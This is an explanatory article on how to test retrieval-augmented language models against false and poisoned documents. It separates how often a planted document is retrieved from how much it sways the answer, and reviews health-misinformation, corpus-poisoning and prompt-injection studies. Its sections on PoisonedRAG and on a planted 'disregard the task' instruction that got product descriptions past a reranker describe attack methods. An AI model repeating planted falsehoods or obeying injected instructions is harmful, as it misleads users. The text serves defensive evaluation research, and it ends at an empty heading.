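# Separating retrieval effects from generation effects when testing retrieval-augmented language models on adversarial documents

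## How a false document reaches an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds documents and a language model uses them to answer a question, instead of relying only on what it learned in training. Companies use RAG to get answers from material their models never trained on, such as internal records, and to reduce invented facts. But when the search returns a false document, the model may repeat the falsehood. Researchers study this with adversarial documents, which someone has deliberately written or altered to produce a wrong answer. Many of their experiments skip the search and put the document straight into the model's input. This measures how the model responds to the document once it has received it, but not how often the search would retrieve it.

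In a RAG system, a retriever scores everything in a collection of documents against the question and returns the best matches. Many systems add a reranker, a slower and more accurate model that reorders those matches. The resulting ordered set of passages is called the context. The generator, a language model, receives the context along with the question and writes the answer.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on health questions, including "Can dupixent treat eczema?" Dupixent is a prescription drug, and the accepted answer is yes. A collection might contain two pages on this question, a hospital's page reporting that Dupixent relieves eczema and a false page claiming that it does nothing.

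### Splitting and scoring

Search systems usually split documents into passages first, and passage sizes vary considerably. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, split the English Wikipedia into about 21 million 100-word passages and put the article's title in front of each. Amirshahi and colleagues used 512-word passages that overlap by 256 words. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) uses 1,200-token passages that overlap by 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

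Splitting a document into passages matters because the retriever then ranks each passage separately. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, give the example of a question about why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The retriever missed the passage with the answer, which mentioned only "the country" because the name appeared in another passage. The hospital's page could fail in the same way if it names Dupixent in the opening paragraph and writes "the drug" after that, while a short false page would stay whole. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) checks for this kind of loss by recording, before retrieval, whether the correct answer is still present at passage sizes from 80 to 140 tokens.

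The older way of scoring passages, still common today, is BM25, a formula that rewards a passage for containing the words of the question. It adds up one term for each question word *t*:

$$\text{score}(q,p)=\sum_{t\in q}\frac{f_t}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{L}{\bar{L}}\right)+f_t}\cdot\log\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}$$

Here $f_t$ is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, $L$ is the passage's length, $\bar{L}$ is the average length, $N$ is the number of passages in the collection, and $n_t$ is the number that contain the word. The constants $k_1$ and $b$ control how much repetition and length matter. The logarithm gives rare words more weight. In a collection of a million passages, a word like "dupixent" that occurs in 100 of them would have a weight of about 9.2, and one like "treat" that occurs in 50,000 would have a weight of about 2.9. The fraction makes each repetition add less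 than the one before. With $k_1=0.9$ and $b=0.4$, the values that Karpukhin and colleagues used, one mention in a passage of average length gives 53% of a word's full weight, two mentions give 69%, and ten give 92%.

The formula doesn't measure whether a document is true. "Dupixent does treat eczema" and "Dupixent does not treat eczema" match the question equally well, and their scores differ only slightly, because the second is one word longer. If the hospital's doctors wrote "dupilumab" (the drug's generic name) and "atopic dermatitis" (the most common form of eczema), their page gets no points for "Dupixent" or "eczema", the two words that matter most, and a false page in everyday language ranks above it.

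Dense retrieval closes much of that gap in vocabulary. A neural network called an encoder turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in the system of Karpukhin and colleagues), so that a question and a passage that answers it end up with similar vectors. They used one encoder for questions, $E_Q$, and another for passages, $E_P$, and took the dot product of the two vectors as the score:

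$$\text{sim}(q,p)=E_Q(q)^{\top}E_P(p)$$

"Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering" gives the example of a question about "the bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, which a dense retriever can match to a passage that calls Sauron a "villain". BM25 adds nothing to the passage's score for that match because the words are different. The encoders are trained on questions, each with a passage that answers it and several that do not, and are adjusted until the answering passage scores higher. This teaches them roughly what an answer to a given question looks like, but a confident false answer can look very much like a true one. Some systems add the BM25 and dense scores together, which helps with vocabulary but still doesn't test whether a passage is true.

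Whichever score it uses, the retriever keeps only the best matches, so a false document can first fail here. If the false Dupixent page ranks below the cutoff, later parts of the system never receive it. Its rank depends as much on the other documents in the collection as on its own wording. The same page might rank first in a collection with three pages on Dupixent and two-hundredth in one with thousands from hospitals.

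### Reranking and the cut to the top k

The retriever has to be fast. Karpukhin and colleagues needed a score that let them compute all the passage vectors in advance, so that only the question needs encoding when a user asks it. This means the retriever encodes the question and the passage separately. A cross-encoder, a common type of reranker, processes both together and can pick up finer connections between them, but it has to run afresh for every pair, so it is practical only for a short list of candidates.

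Nogueira and Cho (2019), in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, describe a simple form of reranking. BM25 fetches perhaps a thousand candidates, a model that needs more computation scores each one again, and the top ten or fifty go on to the answering stage. Their second model was BERT, an early language model, which estimated the probability that each passage was relevant. Recent systems often use shorter lists. *KhyontekAI at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), which matches social media claims to scientific publications, reranks 50 candidates and keeps five. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, have a language model rank ten product descriptions together, and the top five go to the generator.

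The number of passages that reach the generator is called *k*. If *k* is five, the generator receives the fifth passage in full and none of the sixth, even if the two ranked very close together. The reranker might exclude the false page by moving it from fourth to seventh, but it might also let it through by moving it from ninth to second, so reranking alone is not a safeguard. True passages can be excluded too. Leung and colleagues report a question about which of two defendants received the longer prison sentence. The retriever had found both defendants' sentences, but the reranker left one below its threshold, and the model named the wrong defendant.

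### Writing the answer

The last step is mostly pasting text into a prompt. The prompt in *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) consists of an instruction to answer based on the context, then the retrieved passages (five in the main experiments), then the question. Nothing in it marks a passage as reliable or unreliable.

If the false page is among the five, the generator may adopt its claim and answer that Dupixent does not treat eczema. It may also ignore the page and answer from what it learned in training. Leung and colleagues count this as an error, which they call parametric overreliance. In one case, a model was asked for a company's total liabilities, which its documents did not contain, and it worked out a figure from general financial knowledge. Answering from training is a fault when the documents are sound, but it may protect the user when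 one of them is false.

The true passages may also outweigh the false one. Amirshahi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 contexts with eight true passages and two misleading ones, and it mostly kept to the accepted answer. The output alone doesn't show whether a model ignored the false passage or weighed it against better evidence, since the answer is yes in both cases. A researcher could test this by removing the true passages and asking again. If the answer changes to no, the true passages had been keeping it at yes.

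### Harmful pages, adversarial pages and planted instructions

Much of the vocabulary for health documents comes from TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, where research groups run their search systems on shared questions and human assessors judge the results. In its Health Misinformation Track, the organisers used a credible medical source to assign each question about a treatment a stance of helpful or unhelpful. In *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*, Clarke, Maistro and Smucker define a helpful document as one that supports a treatment that works or argues against one that does not. A harmful document does the reverse. A page that recommends putting ice on a burn is therefore harmful, because the stance for that question is unhelpful. A page that warns patients against Dupixent is also harmful, because the stance there is helpful.

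TREC (2021) instructed its assessors to rate a page's usefulness without regard to its correctness, because people who search mistake misinformation for useful information. The false Dupixent page is very useful by that rule, since it answers the question directly. A retriever is therefore correct to rank it first by the ordinary standard of relevance, and there is little reason to expect a system trained to that standard to filter out falsehoods.

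Here, "harmful" pages are ones found in the wild, and "adversarial" pages are ones that somebody made or altered to mislead. Amirshahi and colleagues took their harmful pages from TREC's collections and their adversarial ones from earlier work by Bigdeli and others, who had used language models to reword harmful pages, reverse the facts in helpful ones, or write false pages from only the question and the wrong answer. The distinction is about origin and isn't always visible in the text, since a reworded harmful page makes the same claim as its original. An adversarial document is also called "poisoned" once somebody plants it in the collection that a system searches.

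All of these mislead through their content. A planted instruction, or prompt injection, is text aimed at the language model itself, such as an order to disregard the task and give a certain answer. It succeeds if the model follows it, whether or not the rest of the page contains any false claims. This difference affects both retrieval and generation. A false page about Dupixent stays on topic throughout, but planted instructions have little to do with eczema, so adding them can weaken a page's match to the question and make it lose its place in the ranking. During generation, true passages can outweigh false evidence, but they don't counter a command. Amirshahi and colleagues tested false content about health, while Yin and colleagues tested prompt injection in product descriptions, and neither set of results can be applied to the other kind of attack without further evidence.

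### What a wrong answer leaves open

An experiment has internal validity if its design isolates the cause it is meant to test. If two runs differ only in one passage of the context, and chance variation is controlled, then that passage caused any change in the answer. An experiment has external validity if its result also holds outside the experiment, here in a working system with its own document collection, retriever and reranker. A test can isolate a cause and still describe a situation that rarely occurs in such a system.

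Amirshahi and colleagues put internal validity first. They assume that the documents have already come through retrieval, and they acknowledge that this leaves out ranking errors and retriever bias. Yin and colleagues call a test of this type a frozen context, and they object to it on a specific ground. Altering a document can change whether the retriever still finds it, so the test holds fixed the very thing that the attack may disturb. Their own scheme treats an attack as a chain in which the document has to reach the reranker, then the generator, and only then can affect the answer. (The part of the chain up to the generator's context determines exposure; what the document does from there is its influence.)

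It is hard to work back from a wrong answer to the stage that caused it. Suppose a working system answers that Dupixent does not treat eczema. The false page may have passed every stage and led the model to that answer. But the false page may equally have played no part. The hospital's key sentence may have lost the drug's name when the page was split, so the retriever missed it and the model guessed. Or the hospital's passage may have reached the context and the model misread it. When an attacker's product appears in a list of recommendations, its name at least suggests which document to check, but a bare "no" gives no such clue. Leung and colleagues sorted ordinary errors by the stage that caused them, leaving out adversarial inputs. They warn that even these errors are hard to trace, because early errors lead to later ones.

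A correct answer is no easier to interpret, because the model may have received the false document without being misled by it, or may never have received it. To tell which, a researcher needs a record of what each stage passed on. An experiment that starts with the document already in the context bypasses the retriever and the reranker, so its results can't support claims about either.

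## Choosing which effect to measure

A researcher who wants to know how dangerous a false document is could measure how often it reaches the generator (its exposure), how much it changes the answer once it is there (its influence), or how often the whole system gives a wrong answer because of it. A document can score high on one measure and low on another, so the researcher has to choose which to use before running the experiment.

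### Two conditions for a successful attack

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) drew this distinction early. It studied an attacker who picks a question and a wrong answer, then plants texts in the collection so that the system gives that answer. Each planted text must meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that the text appears among the top *k* passages for the question, and the generation condition is that the generator gives the wrong answer when the text is its only context.

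The retrieval condition is necessary, but the generation condition is more of a rule of thumb. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a text that misleads the model alone is more likely to mislead it alongside other passages. But such a text may still fail next to four true passages, and several texts that each fail alone might succeed together. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) includes controls for this, in which the model answers again with only the poisoned passages in its context, then with one of them at a time.

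Some of the texts that Zou and colleagues tested met only one of the two conditions. They planted five texts for each of 100 questions, and the retriever passed five passages per question to the model. Texts that only repeated the question took all five places, but the system gave the attacker's answer to just 3% of the questions. False passages written without regard to retrieval took 48% of the places, and the system gave the attacker's answer to 69% of the questions.

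The 48% is the average share of the context's five places that planted texts took. It differs from exposure, which is the share of queries with at least one planted text in the context. Unless the model often gave the attacker's answer without a planted text, exposure must have been roughly 69% or more.

### One formula for both

The two conditions correspond to the two factors in this sum, where *q* is the question and *a* is an answer:

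$$P(a\mid q)=\sum_{C}P(C\mid q)\,P(a\mid q,C)$$

Each $C$ is a possible context. The first factor is the probability that the retriever and reranker produce that context, and the second is the probability that the generator then gives the answer. Most retrievers are deterministic, so for a single question and a fixed collection, one context has probability 1 and the rest have probability 0. The probability spreads across several contexts when the researcher averages over many questions or allows for a collection that changes from week to week.

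A retrieval test estimates the first factor, and a fixed-context test estimates the second at contexts the researcher chose. An end-to-end test estimates the whole sum, but its result alone doesn't show which factor made it large or small. *CodePoisonRAG* (2026), which studies poisoned examples for models that write code, therefore reports two rates. The first is the share of queries for which the poisoned example is in the final context after reranking. The second is the share for which, in addition, the generated code contains the security weakness the attacker wanted. The difference between the rates comes from cases where the generator ignored, repaired or avoided the poisoned example.

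Planting a document can also do harm by pushing another one out. If the context has room for five passages and a false page enters, the passage that would have come fifth drops out, and that might be the hospital's page on Dupixent. The effect of planting the page then includes both the influence of the false page and the loss of the true one. *Prevented is Not Protected* separates these by comparing the system's answer with two others. The system gives the first when asked again without the poisoned passages, with the other passages kept in order and no replacements added, so this comparison isolates the influence of the poisoned text. It gives the second from the clean collection, where a different passage would have filled the place.

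### An invented example with 100 queries

Suppose 100 people ask, each in their own words, whether Dupixent treats eczema, and each would get a wrong answer only if the context contained a false page. Page A is short and uses everyday language. Page B imitates a clinical review, so it is more convincing but matches fewer of the questions. All figures here are invented.

| | Page A | Page B |
|---|---|---|
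| Queries for which the page reaches the context | 80 | 20 |
| Wrong answers when the researcher puts the page in all 100 contexts | 30 | 90 |
| Wrong answers from the whole system | 24 | 18 |

The last row is exposure multiplied by influence, which gives 80 × 0.30 = 24 for page A and 20 × 0.90 = 18 for page B. In a fixed-context test, page B looks three times as dangerous as page A, but page A misleads more people.

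Multiplying exposure by influence works only if a page is as convincing for the queries that retrieve it as for the other queries. That may not be true, because clinically worded questions that retrieve page B probably retrieve the hospital's pages too. If page B misled the generator in only 10 of its 20 queries, the fixed-context test could still give 90 wrong answers, but the system would give 10 instead of 18. A researcher who wants to combine exposure and influence therefore needs to record both for the same queries, using the contexts the retriever produced.

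Opposite rankings like these occur in practice. *ToxicRAG* (2026) compares a new attack with earlier ones across twelve combinations of question set and model. Two of the earlier attacks often did better at getting poisoned texts retrieved, but the new one had the highest attack success rate in eleven combinations and tied for the highest in the twelfth. Each result comes from a single run, and the retrieval measures don't track which poisoned text belonged to which question, so these results can't explain the difference.

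### What "perfect retrieval" can mean

Researchers who leave out retrieval often describe this as assuming perfect retrieval, but the phrase covers several set-ups.

A test of generation may always include the true document. Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, tested generators with an "oracle", a hypothetical retriever that returns only correct documents, and treated the result as an upper bound. This setup doesn't show how much worse the answers get when the retriever fails to find the document. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) compares models given every article they needed, plus 20 irrelevant ones, with models given the top ten results from a search of 609 articles. When the prompt asked only for an answer, the models that relied on search scored 22 to 44 percentage points lower. The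 test had only 50 questions. The two setups also drew on different pools of documents, so the gap doesn't measure ranking errors alone.

A system may retrieve the right document but miss the passage that has the answer. *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (2026) includes a test on company filings in which the system is always given the correct filing and only has to find the page. Page recall in the top five results was only 0.60, so about four in ten of the pages with the answer were missing from those results.

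Some models also have trouble when they do receive the right page. *VELD-QA* (2026) compares answers based on only the correct pages with answers based on three retrieved pages. When the three included every correct page, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra lost between 1.9 and 4.2 points, but Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9. In most of its errors, it cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it. Testing with an oracle that returns only correct pages therefore hides errors caused by distracting pages as well as those caused by missed documents.

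If a study of false documents guarantees that the generator also receives a true one, the system will probably look safer than it is, because false documents can mislead the generator most when the retriever has missed the true ones. Filtering the questions can make the system look safer still. *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) simulates the retriever by selecting five valid passages for each question, then discards cases where the generator can't answer correctly from them. This removes questions that the system would have struggled with even without false documents.

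"Perfect retrieval" may instead mean that the adversarial document is always present, as it was when Amirshahi and colleagues gave models a single false page. This setup ignores exposure, or how often the retriever would return the page, which is why page B looked so dangerous. It also ignores the good evidence that a retriever might return alongside the false page.

Other studies freeze the set of candidates, but this doesn't fix which documents reach the generator. In Yin and colleagues' test, the attacked document kept its place among ten candidates, but a reranker still chose which five to pass on. When the candidates came from BM25 and the attacked document started in tenth place, a planted instruction to disregard the task got it into the five for 65% of queries. Three attacks that insert computer-optimised strings of text did so for 5% or less. Readers therefore can't tell from the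 word "frozen" alone whether the document reached the generator. Freezing the list also leaves untested whether the altered document would still have been a candidate.

Finally, the researcher may fix the order of the passages. When Yin and colleagues moved attacked documents from sixth to tenth place in the same list, the reranker became more likely to select them but the generator became less likely to recommend them. Testing only one position would not have shown this.

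Fixing the order of passages can also make two causes hard to separate. When Amirshahi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 ten passages weighted towards one side, the eight majority passages always came first, so changing which side had the majority also changed which side came first. Order made little difference in their tests with two documents, which suggests that the majority mattered more, but that result may not hold for ten passages, which make a much longer context.

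### Why researchers assume it, and when that is enough

The main reason to choose the generator's documents by hand is control over how often each one appears. Amirshahi and colleagues tested 3,250 pages one at a time, each with three wordings of its question, which gave 9,750 answers from each model. If a retriever had picked the pages, many would never have appeared, and others would have appeared too rarely for a reliable estimate. Choosing documents by hand makes it easier to measure how a rare but convincing falsehood affects the generator.

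The choice also depends on how much work each test takes. A fixed-context test needs only prompts and a model, while an end-to-end test also needs a searchable collection. For the biomedical questions in the study by Perçin and colleagues, the collection held 14.9 million texts. Most of the work is in the initial setup, because once a dense retriever has its vectors for the collection, planting another passage means computing only one more vector.

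Researchers also fix the context to compare generators on equal terms. This is a weaker reason, because an end-to-end test can do the same if the retriever and reranker stay unchanged and return the same results each time. Zou and colleagues tested eight models with the same retriever, so one retrieval score for each attack and question set applied to all eight.

Others want a bound on the effect. *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG* (2025) uses ideal passages to set a ceiling for real retrievers, and matches the number of passages for a fair comparison. With adversarial documents, the bound is the worst-case damage if the document reaches the model. But a fixed-context result is a worst case only if the rest of the context is at least as unfavourable as anything the retriever might supply. A context with one false page and four true ones doesn't meet this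 condition when an attacker can plant five false pages, as Zou and colleagues did. Freezing the candidate list doesn't give a worst case either, because the reranker may still drop the document. One attack that Yin and colleagues tested did slightly better in the full pipeline than in the frozen test.

Assuming that the adversarial document reaches the generator is enough if the claim is only about the generator, such as which of two models better resists the same false page, or if the threat begins after retrieval. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) studies an attacker who edits passages the system has already retrieved, so the edited text reaches the generator by definition. The assumption may also be enough if the measured effect is near zero, because a document that has no influence in any likely context does no harm however often the retriever returns it.

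It is not enough for estimating how many users would get a wrong answer, or for ranking attacks by their danger to a working system.

### How the wording of a question acts twice

In the formula, *q* appears in both factors, so changing the wording can change the answer in two ways. Amirshahi and colleagues, for example, used the framing "I've heard that Dupixent can treat eczema. I don't believe that. Right?" The doubt may cause the retriever to return more sceptical pages. It may also make the generator more likely to agree with the user, even if the pages stay the same.

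There is evidence for both paths. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 3,723 pairs of questions about news stories. The questions in each pair cover the same aspect of a story, but one leans left and the other leans right. With all six retrievers they tested, the results shifted towards the question's side. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) argues that, for controversial questions, the mix of views in the retrieved results can carry over into the answer. For the path through the generator, *FramingQA* (2026) keeps the facts fixed and varies what the question presupposes, and the models it tests answer inconsistently.

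Fixing the context closes the path through retrieval. What remains is a controlled direct effect, which Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines as the average change in an outcome when the researcher changes the cause and holds everything in between at a chosen value. If $q_0$ is the neutral wording and $q_1$ is the wording that presupposes the wrong answer, the controlled direct effect of framing is

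$$\text{CDE}(C)=P(a\mid q_1,C)-P(a\mid q_0,C)$$

Amirshahi and colleagues paired the same pages with every wording, so their framing results are of this type. The effect can differ between contexts. On general health questions, GPT-4.1 matched the accepted answer less often when the wording contradicted that answer than when it agreed. The gap was 18 percentage points with a harmful page in the context and 4 with a helpful one.

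Pearl describes a drug that works only when aspirin is present, so its benefit appears in a trial that holds aspirin at a normal dose but not in one that holds it at zero. He advises choosing the fixed value to suit the decision at hand. For a RAG system in use, that means fixing the retrieved context to one that the system's own retriever is likely to produce.

Researchers cannot measure the effect through retrieval by fixing the context. Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect leaves a remainder that depends on which context they fixed. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) rejects the subtraction partly for this reason.

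A better method is to swap the contexts. Pearl points out that the equivalent in medicine would mean testing the same patients both with and without treatment, which is rarely feasible. A RAG system can answer the same question as often as the researcher likes. The researcher can retrieve one context with the neutral wording and another with the inconsistent wording, then give each context to the generator with each wording. With invented figures, the number of correct answers out of 100 might be:

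| | Context retrieved with neutral wording | Context retrieved with inconsistent wording |
|---|---|---|
| Generator receives neutral wording | 90 | 75 |
| Generator receives inconsistent wording | 80 | 60 |

The inconsistent wording reduces the number of correct answers by 30, from 90 to 60. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) gives two ways of dividing such a total. Changing the generator's wording first lowers the score to 80, and then changing the context lowers it to 60, which attributes 10 lost answers to the generator and 20 to retrieval. Changing the context first lowers the score to 75, and then changing the generator's wording lowers it to 60, which attributes 15 to each. The divisions differ because, in this example, the inconsistent wording makes the generator lose more answers when the context is also worse, so it makes sense to report all four scores.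 A fixed-context test using only the neutral context would have measured just the drop from 90 to 80, a third of the total.

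## Measuring a document's influence with the context fixed

The basic comparison is to ask a language model the same question with and without a document and compare the answers. How much the answer changes depends on the question, the document and the rest of the context. Amirshahi and colleagues varied all three in their study of health questions, and how they varied them affects how their results should be interpreted.

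### Choosing questions and documents

The experiments started from two TREC collections. The 2020 collection has 46 questions about COVID-19, such as whether the pneumococcal vaccine prevents it, and its documents are news articles from the first months of the pandemic. The 2021 collection has 35 questions about other treatments, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy, and its documents come from C4, a large set of web pages. TREC's assessors had judged documents for usefulness, correctness and credibility, and a single score combined the three. Scores ranged from -2 to 4 in 2020 and from -3 to 12 in 2021, and harmful documents had negative scores.

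Amirshahi and colleagues used only pages near the ends of each scale. For 2020, a helpful page had to score 4 and a harmful one -2. For 2021, a helpful page had to score 9 or more and a harmful one -2 or less. They used at most ten pages of each kind per question and dropped any question that lacked either kind. That left 22 COVID-19 questions and 27 general ones, with 422 helpful pages and 296 harmful ones in total.

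This makes the results easier to interpret, because every page clearly supports one answer. But the test leaves out the vague and half-right pages that real search results also include. It also leaves out questions for which the collection had no helpful page, and on those questions, other results in a real search would be least likely to contradict a false page.

The adversarial documents from Bigdeli and others come in six kinds. Rewriter and Paraphraser pages are reworded harmful pages, and Fact-Inversion pages are helpful pages with the facts reversed. A language model wrote the Liar pages from only the question, its description and the wrong answer. For the two kinds of few-shot adversarial prompting (FSAP) pages, the model also received examples of harmful pages. These examples were about the same question for FSAP-IntraQ and about other questions for FSAP-InterQ.

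### One document at a time

In the main test, each model answered each question with a single document in its context, and once more with no document. Another language model then classified the stance of every answer. Ground-truth alignment, or alignment for short, is the share of answers whose stance matches the accepted one. These are the results for GPT-4.1 when the question had its neutral wording:

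| Document in the context | General health (2021) | COVID-19 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 86.3% |
| Helpful | 98.2% | 95.3% |
| Harmful | 37.7% | 70.3% |
| Paraphraser | 62.9% | 83.4% |
| Rewriter | 60.7% | 86.0% |
| Fact-Inversion | 34.5% | 78.8% |
| FSAP-InterQ | 20.5% | 59.6% |
| FSAP-IntraQ | 6.1% | 39.9% |
| Liar | 4.4% | 19.2% |

The row with no document is essential because it approximates what the model would have answered from its training. An alignment of 37.7% would be an improvement for a model that started at 20%, but it is a loss of 51 percentage points for GPT-4.1, which started at 88.9%. This high baseline also explains why helpful pages raised alignment so little on general health questions, where the model had only 11 points left to gain.

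Each question counts once in the baseline row but once per document in the other rows. A question with ten harmful pages therefore has ten times the weight in the harmful row of a question with one. If the questions with the most harmful pages are also the hardest, part of the drop from 88.9% to 37.7% comes from the change in weights. Averaging within each question first, then across questions, avoids this problem.

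The other five models follow the same broad pattern: GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Phi-4, Llama 3 8B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. With a Liar page on general health, GPT-5 had an alignment of 2.6% and Llama 3 8B, a much smaller and older model, had 0.4%. GPT-5 did better on COVID-19, with 31.1% against 19.2%. So when the only document was a fluent page written for the question, a stronger model gave little protection on general health and some on COVID-19.

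### Why the reworded pages did less damage

With neutral questions, rewritten falsehoods were less damaging than the originals for all six models on both collections. On general health questions, GPT-4.1's alignment was 60.7% with Rewriter pages and 62.9% with Paraphraser pages, compared with 37.7% with harmful pages that people had written. On COVID-19 questions, its alignment with a Rewriter page was almost the same as with no document.

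Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that reworded pages inherit the limitations of their sources and can read less naturally. That might explain why they did less damage than Liar pages, but not why they did less damage than the human-written pages. Rewording may also have softened the claims. A language model trained to avoid medical misinformation may add a caveat when it rewrites a false page, and some reworded pages may no longer support the wrong answer. The easiest way to check would be to classify the stance of every document before the test and report separately on those that don't clearly support the wrong answer.

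The two averages here also weight the same questions differently, because there are 229 Rewriter pages for the general health questions but only 175 harmful pages. Matching each reworded page with its own source would remove that difference.

*Worse than Zero-shot?*, which presents a fact-checking dataset, argues that tests built on clean contexts and artificially injected noise don't reflect real conditions and often overestimate RAG systems. The reworded pages fit this concern, since a test using only those pages would have made GPT-4.1 look safer than a test using real harmful pages. The Liar pages are just as artificial, but they would have made it look much less safe.

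### The gap between COVID-19 and general health

False pages misled all six models less on the COVID-19 questions than on the other set. GPT-4.1 did about equally well on both sets with no document, but with a harmful page its alignment was 33 points higher on COVID-19. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model responds, emphasized COVID-19 more than topics like duct tape for warts, but they did not test this explanation.

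Other explanations are possible, because the two collections differ in more than their topic. The COVID-19 documents are news articles from early 2020, and an article that mentions a treatment in passing may be less persuasive than a web page devoted to it. *HealthContradict* (2025), a test built on pairs of contradictory health documents from TREC, excludes the 2020 collection as incompatible with the other years because of both its topic and its use of news documents.

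The Liar pages help to narrow this down. The model that wrote them worked from the question, so the news articles could not have made them less persuasive, yet the gap remains. With a Liar page, GPT-5's alignment was 2.6% on general health and 31.1% on COVID-19, so the source of the documents can't be the whole explanation. However, the model that wrote the Liar pages may have produced weaker falsehoods about COVID-19, perhaps because of its own training. That would leave the same gap even if the models that read the pages had no special resistance.

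A more direct test would run the same documents through two versions of an open model, one from before post-training and one from after. If the gap appears only in the later version, that would support the explanation. If the earlier version also shows it, the reason may be that the original training data contained more about COVID-19.

Some later evidence makes it less likely that models generally resist COVID-19 misinformation. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence* (Amirshahi, 2026), a master's thesis that includes the health study, adds a second study in which five models judge claims against evidence. One set of claims is about COVID-19 and the other consists of rumours in the news. The models often reversed their verdicts when given evidence for the opposite side, and this happened on both sets of claims. Judging a claim is a different task from answering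 a health question, so these results don't settle the matter.

### Adding a true document

To test a misleading page's influence when a helpful page is also present, Amirshahi and colleagues put one of each in the context, in both orders, using up to ten pairs per question for each combination. They ran this test only with GPT-4.1.

Their clearest figures are for general health questions with consistent wording, which presupposes the right answer. With a Liar page alone, alignment was 1.7%. Adding a helpful page raised it to 39.1% when the helpful page came first and 45.0% when it came second. With FSAP-IntraQ pages, adding a helpful page raised alignment from 7.4% to 41.1% and 48.8%, respectively.

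Amirshahi and colleagues present this as a sign that helpful evidence protects the model, but the protection is only partial. With the same wording, GPT-4.1 had an alignment of 92.5% with no document and 97.4% with a helpful page alone. Adding a Liar page to a helpful one therefore lowered its alignment by more than 50 points, so users would have been better off if the model had received neither page.

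They also conclude that order made little difference, since the confidence intervals mostly overlap. But in every case where the text gives figures, alignment was 6 to 8 points higher when the helpful page came second. They tested both orders and reported each, which seems safer than assuming that order doesn't matter. The models in the thesis's claim study were also sensitive to order.

### Eight passages against two

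Contexts in working systems are often longer than two documents. For these, Amirshahi and colleagues split the documents into passages, had a reranker order the passages within each category, and combined the top eight from one side with the top two from the other. (They also let the reranker fill all ten places from the mixed documents, but that result depends on ranking as well as influence.)

With eight helpful passages, GPT-4.1's alignment on general health questions was 100% for every kind of adversarial document, as long as the wording was neutral or consistent. With eight Liar passages and two helpful ones, it fell to 4.35% even with consistent wording. The kind of adversarial document also made a large difference. On COVID-19 questions, alignment was 93.76% with eight Rewriter passages and 24.95% with eight Liar passages.

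These figures rest on very few answers. The percentages are consistent with one answer each to 23 general health questions and 16 COVID-19 questions, fewer than the 27 and 22 in the single-document test. If so, 4.35% is one question out of 23, and a single changed answer moves the result by 4 to 6 points. The difference between 4% and 100% is far too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences between kinds of document could be.

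Amirshahi summarises the health study as showing that even one helpful document in an otherwise adversarial pool substantially improves robustness. The results for pairs of one helpful and one false page support this, but those for the pool with eight Liar passages don't. Even with two helpful passages in that pool, GPT-4.1 stayed close to the 1.7% it had with a Liar page and no helpful page. How much a true passage protects seems to depend on how many false ones accompany it, and perhaps on its position, since the false passages always came first in that pool.

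### Inserting a passage among retrieved ones

In all of these tests, the researchers chose both the true documents and the false ones. In *Toward Robust RALMs*, however, Park and Lee (2024) used real search results for the rest of the context. For each question, a dense retriever fetched five passages from Wikipedia, and a model answered from them. The model then answered again with one extra passage inserted at a random position.

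They scored the change with a measure called RAD, for robustness under additional document:

$$\text{RAD}=\frac{\text{questions answered correctly before and after the insertion}}{\text{questions answered correctly before the insertion}}\times 100$$

A RAD of 84 means that the model kept 84% of its correct answers. An alignment of 84% is not comparable because it counts every question, including those the model would have got wrong anyway. RAD ignores any question that the extra passage helps the model get right.

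Park and Lee use "adversarial" for a passage that distracts without answering the question, such as a passage about the first Fields Medal, a mathematics prize, when the question is about the first Nobel Prize in physics. They separately tested "conflicting" passages, which state a wrong answer and are a closer match to a Liar page.

On Natural Questions, a standard set of general-knowledge questions, the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model kept 84% of its correct answers after a distracting passage but only 58% after a conflicting one. It switched to the conflicting passage's false answer in 33% of cases. After a conflicting passage, GPT-4o-mini kept 75% of its correct answers and switched to the false answer in 16% of cases. In the remaining 9%, its answer changed to something else, so counting only switches to the false answer would have missed over a third of the correct answers it lost.

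Park and Lee also ran a control that Amirshahi and colleagues lack, repeating the test with a random passage that the retriever had fetched for another question. When the five original passages contained the answer, GPT-4o-mini kept 91% of its correct answers after a distracting passage was added and 97% after a random one was added. About a third of the loss therefore came from adding any text at all, and without the control it would have been attributed to what the passage was about.

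Distracting passages did more harm when retrieval had failed. When none of the five passages contained the answer, the correct response was "unanswerable". Mistral, another 7-billion-parameter model, kept 49% of these correct responses after a distracting passage and 75% after a random one. When the passages did contain the answer, the figures were 89% and 95%.

Inserting a passage at a random position doesn't fully reproduce retrieval. A retriever would probably rank a passage written for the question near the top, whereas random placement averages over all positions. The inserted passage also doesn't replace another one, so the test doesn't measure the harm from losing a true passage.

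### Ordinary passages and passages that answer

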